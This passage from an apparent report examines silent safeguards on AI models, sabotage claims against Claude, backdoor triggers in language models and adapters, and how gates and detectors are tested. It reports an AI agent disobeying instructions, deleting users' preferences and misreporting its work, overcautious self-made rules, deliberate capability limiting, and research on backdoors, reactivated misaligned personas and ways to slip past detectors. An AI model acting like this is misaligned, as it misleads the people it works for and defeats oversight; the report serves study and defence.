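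The third objection is that users also come to doubt answers the gate did not weaken. Suppose ordinary answers are wrong 10% of the time and weakened ones 50%. If the gate weakens 0.03% of answers, about one wrong answer in 670 is a weakened one. In an organisation where the gate weakens 30% of answers, 68% of the wrong answers are weakened ones. Most users therefore have almost no reason to suspect the gate and a few have good reason, but they can't find out which group they are in if they aren't told when the gate switches. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author spoke to could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguards, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

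### Why biology and cybersecurity got a notice

Anthropic reserved silent safeguards for AI development, where it said it was uncertain how severe the risks were. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that this choice is odd if silence protects better. Interconnects asked why Anthropic had not simply used a visible classifier for AI research too.

Lack of time partly explains why the fallback for AI development was silent at first. In the other fields, Anthropic could build on earlier classifiers, according to the launch post. But it switched AI development to visible fallback within days, which suggests that a visible version did not need much more work. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) explains that it put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly and would improve precision later. In June, Anthropic could therefore choose between a narrow silent gate and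 a broad visible one, while a gate that was both narrow and visible needed more time.

There are also good reasons to tell users in the other two fields, whether or not Anthropic had them in mind. Fallback limits what an attacker can get, as explained earlier, and a silent false alarm could be dangerous. If a programmer asks Fable to check a payment system for vulnerabilities and a weakened Fable finds none, the programmer may release the system with a serious flaw. A notice would at least prompt a second check.

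Silent interventions are hardest to notice when answers are hard to check, which is also when innocent users most need to know that something has changed. Anthropic has since shown that it can respond to probing and still notify users. When it tightened Fable's cybersecurity classifier after the Amazon report, it kept notifying users, so programmers could see the extra false alarms and complain.

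### Promises about the model and promises about the system

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the hidden limit "plausibly" ran contrary to a commitment in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. As Forethought quotes it, the constitution asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

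The hedge is fair because the passage describes what Claude should do, and in June Anthropic imposed the limit on Claude from outside. A steered model is arguably not deceiving anybody, since it has not chosen to hold back. On that reading, though, the constitution protects users only from the model and not from changes the company makes around it, which is the gap that worries Forethought.

The same mechanism could make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or make an impartial one favour a government. A company could target one political party or one person, and could turn the change on and off quickly. Forethought argues that such a change would be far easier to hide than a change to the goals of training. It also expects that once companies can do this, governments could press them to do it.

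Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. Companies would have to prominently disclose any other conditional interventions, and employees could treat a breach as grounds for whistleblowing. Forethought also suggests "system specs", which would apply the commitments in a constitution to the whole deployed system, including its detectors and adapters. Third parties would later verify compliance, but Forethought concedes that such promises offer rather weak protection until then.

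In the June case, Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit, but deep in a long document, so only the poor placement would have violated the pledge. If Anthropic had announced the policy at the top of its launch post, the policy might have met the pledge, but users would still not have known which answers it affected. A system spec based on the constitution would be stricter, because it would require the system to make clear when it was giving less than full help.

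### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November, users accused Claude of secretly spoiling their work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported complaints across a range of uses, including AI research. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reported that Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had a contract with Anthropic, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research at every stage. He published a tool, DoNotSabotage, to keep his work away from Claude.

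Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the complaints in detail. An artist known as Astropulse used Claude to help build a model that draws pixel art, and the model still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps. A model built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. The difference is large, but it comes from one attempt with each assistant. Astropulse also alleged that Claude had built something other than what it described, which could be sabotage or a serious ordinary failure.

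The other complaint came from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper. He asked Neon to audit his company's code for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models", wording that made a finding of sabotage more likely. Neon reported that Claude had sabotaged an IQ estimator and made the matching system ignore members' skin-tone preferences.

Kozloski then published a timeline and redacted exhibits, which are better evidence than the audit. Keeper's machine-learning lead had asked Claude to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. By Kozloski's account, one of Claude's helper agents then labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", another added skin tone, and a third deleted the preferences after a review agent had recommended leaving the decision to a human. Claude later wrote in a draft message that every preference was included. According to Keeper, about 6.5% of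 members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

If the timeline is accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and misreported what it had done. Neither of the limits Anthropic has disclosed explains this. A dating app's preferences have nothing to do with frontier language models, and the code change lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, not Fable. The rule also discarded preferences about features the system did not track, such as freckles, which looks more like careless programming than a plan.

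Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. Infobae reported that he attributed the behaviour to overcaution, explaining that Claude makes up rules for itself during long tasks and keeps following them when they no longer help. He advised users to have Claude review those rules and drop the unnecessary ones. Keeper's timeline fits his explanation fairly well, since another agent picked up the skin-tone rule a month later on a new task. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work.

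Arbus also denied that Anthropic weakens answers about AI research while the model is running, apart from the first two days of Fable 5. But he confirmed that Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2 through training, so that it would stay close to Opus 5.5 in research on language models. According to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, the model's documentation states that this limit does not affect ordinary programming.

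The newsletter thezvi reports a related detail from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The newsletter speculates that Anthropic weakened the model to keep it below a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's admission makes deliberate weakening credible, but the motive is unconfirmed.

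A limit trained into the model needs no gate. The same weights answer every request, so there is no switch to announce, and users can expect at most a general disclosure of the limit. Such a limit is easier to measure than a silent gate because testers' requests meet the same limit as everyone else's, but it can still look like sabotage to someone who does not know about it. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests.

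| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 silently weakened some answers about AI development in June | Anthropic disclosed and later confirmed it |
| Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's ability in language-model research through training | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Claude removed skin-tone preferences at Keeper against instructions | Keeper's head published redacted records |
| Claude deliberately spoils machine-learning work | Users allege it, without a controlled comparison in the cases above |
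| Anthropic still weakens answers about AI research while the model runs | Anthropic denies it, and outsiders cannot check directly |

### Why outsiders struggle to tell

A bad answer looks the same whether a gate caused it or the model made a mistake. To tell them apart, a user would have to run the same request many times with the gate on and again with it off, and only the provider can turn it off. Rewording the request to avoid the trigger also changes the task. The 95 attempts in the earlier example were for a user who already had one prompt that set off the gate and another that did not.

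Asking the model whether it has switched doesn't help much, because a steered model has no dependable way of detecting that someone has altered its hidden states. Schirano complained that when he confronted Claude, it admitted a mistake without explaining it. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, responded to such evidence by saying that chatbots almost always apologise, even when they made the right choice. He still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, and he cited the limits in Fable 5.2.

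In an earlier dispute in spring 2026, users of the programming tool Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse, and some suspected a deliberate downgrade. Çıtak (2026) reported in *Anthropic denies intentional slowdown of Claude Code* that the company denied this. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, found that Anthropic had first implied nothing was wrong and only later acknowledged engineering errors. The users had noticed a real problem, even if those who suspected intent were mistaken, so a company's first denial is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

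Outside benchmarks can mislead too. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* describes a test by the platform BridgeBench in which Claude's accuracy appeared to fall from 83.3% to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two runs used different sets of tasks and that performance on comparable tasks had changed only modestly. Anthropic had meanwhile changed Claude's default effort level for answers, which could alter results even with no detector or gate involved.

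In November, Arbus asked affected users for their session identifiers, which they can find with the `/status` command. Anthropic can use these to look up whether one of the withdrawn restrictions was active in a particular session. Users cannot see that record, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

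## Can an adapter carry a trigger that nobody declared?

A model can learn during training to behave normally unless a certain pattern appears in the input. Researchers call this switch a backdoor if somebody planted it on purpose. An adapter can carry one too, because training shapes an adapter in the same way as a whole model.

| | Declared gate | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Where the detector sits | In a separate probe, classifier or rule | Among the weights that do the model's ordinary work |
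| Who can inspect it | The developer, who can log its score and read its threshold | Nobody directly, because it produces no separate score |
| How to turn it off | Set the gate to 0 | Remove the adapter that carries it, or, in a whole model, find the parts responsible or retrain |

### The Gaperon models

The best-studied example is harmless and comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers, some of whom also worked on the studies below, trained it so that a three-word Latin phrase makes it continue an English text in French, and a second phrase makes it continue in German. A program can easily identify the output language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French phrase works 98.9% of the time.

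Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the parts of the model that respond to the trigger phrases. Any odd piece of Latin might disturb a model, so for each language they wrote ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, overall and in each word. They then used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one component's output with its output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The results showed that the trigger signal forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

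They also compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Attention heads are the units within an attention layer that carry information between tokens in parallel. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were in both groups, far more than expected by chance. The trigger therefore seems to work partly through heads that the model normally uses for that language. The evidence is stronger for German, because removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

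Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French phrase through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They scored each run by how much the model preferred French words to English ones, and corrupted the phrase with random noise to get a baseline. The share of the switch that a component restores is

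recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted) × 100%

If the triggered score is 5.5 and the corrupted score is −0.9, both close to the observed medians, the gap between them is 6.4. A head that raises the corrupted score to −0.7 recovers 0.2 of that gap, or about 3%.

No single head did better than that. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the phrase's nine tokens into the hidden state of its last token, and the ten strongest heads together account for only 20% to 25% of the effect. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, every head's effect dropped to nearly zero. When they kept the three words whole and changed only their order, four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 69.8% of the time. The model had learned a broader trigger than the exact phrase, so the people who plant a trigger may not know every input that activates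 it.

In the middle layers, from about 17 to 26, probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English. But corrupting the last token's hidden state at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must still have been present in those layers. The feed-forward network in the last layer, which processes each token separately, then turns the signal into a preference for French and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

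Some of these numbers depend on how the researchers corrupted the phrase. Restoring the hidden state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they corrupted the phrase with noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common English words. Later layers gave nearly the same results with both methods. The researchers did not repeat the single-head measurement with common words, so the 3% limit is less certain than the last layer's role.

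### Detecting a trigger is not controlling it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, asked which parts of the model recognise the phrase and which make the language change. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature counted as a good detector if it was active on triggered prompts and inactive on two comparison sets, ordinary translation requests and random training text. It counted as controlling the language switch only if removing it stopped the switch or adding it produced the switch without the phrase.

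At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found near-perfect detectors in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state. In one run on the attention output, the best detector had an F1 of 1.0. But adding features from that run to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing them didn't weaken the switch. In the hidden state, adding one feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing a selected group of features cut the triggered French rate from 82% to 3%.

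For German, removing features cut the triggered rate from 92% to zero, but adding them produced German at most 1% of the time in tests across the layers. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained on too little German for one added direction to make it produce the language. They report the best of many runs for each part of the model, so the figures show what can work rather than what usually does. The behaviour was also harmless, and a trigger for something dangerous might work differently.

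The same distinction matters for declared gates. The developer connects the detector to the gate, so we already know that a high score opens it. But a probe's accuracy at one layer is not a reason to steer at that layer, and an accurate detector doesn't show that the adapter behind the gate changed the answers. Testing that requires switching the adapter off on triggered inputs and on for others, then comparing the results. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a signal is absent, because Kulumba and colleagues' language probes missed one that was controlling the output.

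### Switches that nobody planned

A model can also learn a trigger by accident. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies and found that each could leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the original training data.

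The researchers asked eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. It also covers a variant of the third remedy, in which the training prompts say that the insecure code is for teaching.

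| Remedy | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| The same mix | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Train on 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41 |
| Say in training that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1 |

The cues alone don't explain these results, because GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the teaching cue. But the size of the effect varies a lot. Training on good examples afterwards left very little bad behaviour, and only on two of the eight questions. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the teaching cue.

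The trigger can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1 with a small dataset that teaches the model to answer as Hitler when a prompt uses a particular format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation said Hitler 31% of the time, while most inoculated models did so no more than 1% of the time. But when they put the training instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction with the opposite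 meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results differed widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

These were small fine-tuning experiments, and none used reinforcement learning. Anthropic has reported that inoculation cuts emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues found some evidence that the source of the answers matters. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, the training instruction brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. The remedies are still useful because they remove most of the bad behaviour that ordinary users would meet, but a developer who sees a clean test may wrongly assume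 that none is left.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) provides some evidence about what sets off these accidental triggers. It reports that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when the prompt's hidden state is closer to that of the training context, and that similarity in hidden states predicts this better than similarity in wording. The learned gate therefore behaves somewhat like GRACE's radius, although, as with Gaperon, hidden-state similarity may predict the behaviour without causing it.

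*ContextLift* (2026) traces the problem to training data in which a context appears only with bad answers, and adds good answers in the same context to address this. The remedy covers only the contexts that the developer includes, and the tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) instead restores the inoculation prompt during further training and teaches the model to answer as it does without the prompt. Both remedies require the developer to know roughly what the trigger is.

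### Adapters from third parties

An adapter can carry an undeclared trigger, and an ordinary accuracy test can miss it. Public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and someone who downloads one usually has its weights but not its training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes adapters built to flag prompt injections. The backdoored ones stayed about 95% accurate on normal inputs but labelled attacks harmless when the trigger was present.

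The check that takes the least compute uses only the adapter's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers describing the size and shape of its changes to four attention matrices. They trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no mistakes on any of three model families.

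That result is narrow because each family needed its own classifier, the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the scan. Zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. If backdoored adapters are as rare as harmful requests, most flagged adapters would be clean even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

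Lelle found that a weight scan that works on one base model may not work on another. The best weight statistic had an AUC of 1.0 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on a related model with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 0.65 is a rough estimate because the larger model's test set had only four clean adapters.

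Running the adapter on many test phrases generalized better, and the same threshold worked on the larger model. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, this separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without a false alarm. With a different kind of trigger, however, one of its two measures failed completely. A person scanning an unknown adapter can't tell what kind of trigger it might have or whether any of the test phrases resemble it.

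Scanners sometimes get close to a trigger without finding it exactly. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks every token in the vocabulary of image-generating models and reports that most tokens close to the trigger also set off the backdoor. Random sampling is much less productive. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

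Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to reconstruct the trigger from what the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. It may miss triggers that depend on context, the kind that Dubiński and colleagues found.

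A scan can prove that a backdoor exists by finding an input that reliably triggers the behaviour. A clean result shows only that the scan found no trigger of the kinds it can detect. It also applies only to the scanned file, because compressing a model can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the full version (Evans and Tanner, 2026, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*).

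Some defences work while the adapter is running instead of trying to clear it in advance. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors a small part of the adapter's internal activity and rejects individual inputs that cause unusual spikes. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, but this adds another detector, which can reject harmless inputs or miss triggered ones.

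## How can such a system be tested before it is relied on?

A general test set barely tests an adapter whose gate opens on one request in a thousand. On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the gate opens once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it never opens. Even if every answer produced with the adapter were wrong, the average score would fall by only about a tenth of a point.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 compares Mythos 5 without deployment safeguards to Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active. On Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, the share of harmless responses was 97.09% for Mythos and 96.94% for Fable, a difference within the margin of error. On sensitive but acceptable requests, Mythos refused 0.03% and Fable 0.01%. The refusal count could hardly have revealed false alarms, because when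 the system switches to Opus 4.8 by mistake, Opus answers the request and the grader sees no refusal.

A tester needs inputs chosen to contain the trigger. A sensible plan is to test the detector on its own first and the running service last.

### Measuring the detector alone

Testers run the detector on labelled inputs with no adapter attached and count each kind of error. Seeing no errors doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

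(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

No errors in 3,000 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 0.1%. The table gives the upper bound for other results.

| Errors seen | 300 trials | 3,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% | 0.035% |

Testers need separate samples to measure missed triggers and false alarms, because 3,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm don't show how often the detector misses a trigger. When triggers are rare, half the flags can be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

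This calculation depends on the trials being independent. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, with ten episodes for each vulnerability. If all 410 were independent, three misses would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 1.9%. But if all three misses came from one vulnerability, it would be fairer to count one miss in 41 trials, which would raise the bound to about 11%.

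The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and attackers look for inputs that don't. In a private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 produced no successful jailbreak. If they are treated as independent trials, the success rate would be below 0.15%. The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of the same cybersecurity safeguards and, within a few hours, found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. About two days later, the institute could sometimes get through several steps of a longer attack. The bounty's participants couldn't automate their attempts or rewind a conversation after a block, which probably explains some of the difference.

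### Forcing the gate on and off

An accurate detector is no use if the adapter it switches on gives bad answers. To test the adapter separately from the detector, testers override the gate and run every input twice, once with the adapter off and once with it on. They do this for both matching and ordinary inputs, which gives four sets of results.

Suppose an adapter is meant to improve answers to requests for personal medical advice. Testers collect 1,000 such requests and 1,000 ordinary ones, and graders mark each answer as acceptable or not.

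| | Gate forced off | Gate forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Matching inputs | 60% acceptable | 90% acceptable |
| Ordinary inputs | 95% acceptable | 70% acceptable |

The adapter fails on 10% of matching inputs even when it is always on, and a better detector can't fix those failures. The adapter also damages answers to ordinary inputs, so the system depends on the detector to keep it off for those inputs.

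If the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, testers can predict how the whole system should score:

- matching inputs: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%
- ordinary inputs: 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 95% = 94.5%

Testers then let the detector control the gate and compare the results with the forced runs. Suppose the system scores 94.5% on ordinary inputs but only 76% on matching ones. The missing 8 points have two likely causes, which testers can tell apart using the forced runs. With randomness turned off, each answer should match the one from the forced run with the same gate setting. If it doesn't, something is going wrong at the switch.

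If the answers do match, the detector is missing the inputs on which the base model performs worst, which an average recall of 80% does not show. For example, the base model's 60% might be an average of 70% on the requests that the detector catches and 20% on those it misses. The system would then score 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 20%, which is 76%.

The four cells also show whether the adapter is worth having. In a million requests of which 1,000 match, this system produces 160 more acceptable answers to medical questions and about 5,000 fewer to other requests. A developer might still accept this tradeoff if the medical errors were dangerous and the others trivial.

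For rerouting, forcing the gate on means sending every input to the fallback model. Outsiders usually can't force the gate off, so they can't measure how the main model would have done on the diverted inputs. In Agents' Last Exam, the test of AI agents described earlier, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks, about five points below Fable's rate on the tasks it kept. Without Fable's own score on the diverted tasks, outsiders can't tell how much of that gap diversion caused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also gives a score of 15.8% for Opus 4.8 running alone, so the diverted tasks may have been slightly easier than the rest.

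### Testing the switch itself

A forced gate stays in one position throughout a test, so the test doesn't cover switching. The faults described earlier, such as rounded weights, affected neighbours and stale caches, each need a separate test.

To check that removing an adapter restores the original weights, the program computes a checksum of every weight matrix before merging the adapter and again after removing it. The checksums differ if even one bit has changed. Testers should merge and remove several different adapters in turn, because the errors from one adapter alone do not build up.

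To check whether a flagged request affects others in its batch, testers run 32 ordinary requests together, then replace one with a flagged request of the same length, run the batch again, and compare the other 31 answers. They keep the length the same because hardware may round differently when a batch changes shape. To check whether cached data carries over when the gate switches, they send one prompt with the gate off, then on, then off again, and compare each answer with that of a freshly started server.

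A mismatch in any of these tests is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass covers only the combinations the testers tried. Some faults depend on timing, so the tests are worth repeating on a busy server and with adapter switches in the middle of an answer.

Rerouting needs a separate test for each product, because Fable 5's apps and API handle flagged requests differently. According to Anthropic, some other interfaces always reroute flagged requests and don't let anyone change this.

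### Running the detector without acting on it

Test sets contain the inputs that developers thought of, often with extra weight on hard ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent average traffic. Developers can therefore also test the detector on live traffic. For some weeks, the detector scores real requests and the program records what the gate would have done, without changing the answers users get. Any existing safety detector stays active during the trial.

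The trial measures false alarms well but missed triggers poorly. Suppose the detector flags 5,000 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 900 of those contain the trigger. Precision is then 18%. To look for misses, the reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen requests from the 995,000 that the detector passed, and find no triggers. By the rule of 3 / n, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed triggers is still 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 requests, so recall could be as low as 47%. Reading more requests that score just below the threshold helps find near misses, but not triggers that the detector scores as clearly harmless.

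Anthropic used a related method for Fable 5.1, replaying old traffic instead of scoring new requests. It sampled cybersecurity requests that users had sent to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of those each set of classifiers blocked. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the model's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. This is better evidence than users' posted complaints, though the language model may have mislabelled some sessions, and people may bring different work to a stronger model. Anthropic drew the sample of requests to find vulnerabilities from its monitoring probes, so the sample probably excludes requests that those probes missed.

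No trial of this kind can show how people react to a switch. Once the gate is active, some users will reword their requests, some will leave, and a few will test which inputs trigger it. A developer can learn about these reactions by first turning the gate on for a small share of users.

### Logging the path and measuring again

After launch, the log should record the detector's version and score, the gate's decision, and which model or adapter wrote the answer. Test scores are hard to interpret without the last item. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on how the testers treated the questions the model refused. When OpenAI decides whether a model has become dangerous, it instead counts refusals as successes, so that they cannot make the model look less capable than it is.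 A customer choosing a model needs a score that counts refusals as the product handles them, while someone assessing danger needs a score that uses OpenAI's rule or comes from a run without the gate.

Every update to the detector or the model requires new measurements. A probe is especially fragile because retraining the model changes the hidden states that the probe reads. Participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found only two jailbreaks, each for a single task, but they were attacking Opus 4.8 with a probe trained for that model. Fable 5 has its own probe, which Anthropic lists among the reasons for caution.

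The tests also change. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced two broken tasks in its automated attack test, added others and upgraded the grader. It then reran the test on three older models so that all four scores were comparable.

### What developers disclose about gated configurations

The Fable 5 card tests Mythos in some sections, to measure what the underlying model can do, and Fable in others, to measure what the public gets. Anthropic calls the gated version's results on harmful requests a "point-in-time snapshot" because classifier settings differ between products and change on a different schedule from the models.

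The card gives no capability scores for Fable in cybersecurity, where the gate matters most. Anthropic infers that Fable must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 there, because the classifiers fired consistently on its hacking tests. The inference is plausible, but on ExploitBench the safeguards flagged an episode after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. In a deployed system with fallback on, Opus would then continue from Fable's work and might do better than it would alone.

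Anthropic tested the gated version with an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation after a block. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again compared the same weights with and without the gate. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, the model scored 60.9% without the gate (Mythos 5.1) and 55.8% with it (Fable 5.1). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks aren't about cybersecurity. Anthropic gives each score a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 10 points.

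Anthropic also turned on Fable 5.1's classifiers and fallback and repeated part of its behavioural audit, in which one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. Behaviour became slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models are less well aligned than Fable, though Anthropic points out that they are also less capable of giving dangerous help. The repeat used only simulated tools and ran about 720 investigations per model, compared with 4,100 in the main audit.

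Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Fable 5.2's underlying model before release. Such tests measure the capabilities the gate must contain, but they don't show how well the gate works. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards resemble those of Opus 5.5, so the measurements of Fable 5.1's detector may not apply to Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also output text expressing suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

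### When the detector fails or times out

A detector can crash, run out of time or return a meaningless score. The system then has to continue as normal or take the cautious path, and the developer should decide which in advance. If the program treats a missing score as zero, the gate will stay off, so the developer may have chosen to continue as normal without realising it.

Without a score, the chance that a request is harmful is the share of harmful requests in the traffic. The cautious path is worthwhile if that share is above F / (F + M), the ratio given earlier for a single request, where F is how bad a false alarm is and M is how bad a miss is. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, a service with one harmful request in 10,000 should continue as normal, but a service with one in 100 should take the cautious path.

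This reasoning applies to an outage that affects everybody. A timeout on one request is different because the sender may have caused it. An attacker who finds that very long inputs make the detector time out could use them to get past it. A service can therefore reasonably treat an isolated timeout as suspicious, even if it keeps running normally through a general outage.

If the detector fails, the effect of leaving the adapter off depends on the adapter's purpose. Users still get the base model's answer when the adapter only adds specialist knowledge, but they lose a safeguard when it prevents dangerous help. In a system that reroutes detected inputs to a fallback model, the cautious response to a failure is to send all traffic there, but that model may have enough servers for only a twentieth of it. Testers can check how the system handles these failures by deliberately stopping the detector,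 slowing it down and feeding the gate invalid scores.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to use new, complicated controllers that nobody could fully verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks the complicated controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the machine reaches a state the simple controller couldn't recover from.

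Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second. The trusted controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the complicated controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car could have travelled 2.0 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second, and would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the trusted controller now if the obstacle is less than 43.2 metres away. If the measurements and the brakes are reliable, the car never hits the obstacle, however badly the complicated controller behaves.

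That guarantee depends on a precise definition of danger, a measurable state and equations for what happens next, and language models have none of these. No formula separates a harmful answer from a harmless one, so the monitor is a trained detector that makes errors. It can't detect what an attacker has already learned elsewhere. It may also act too late, because a fallback model can't take back text that the user has already read.

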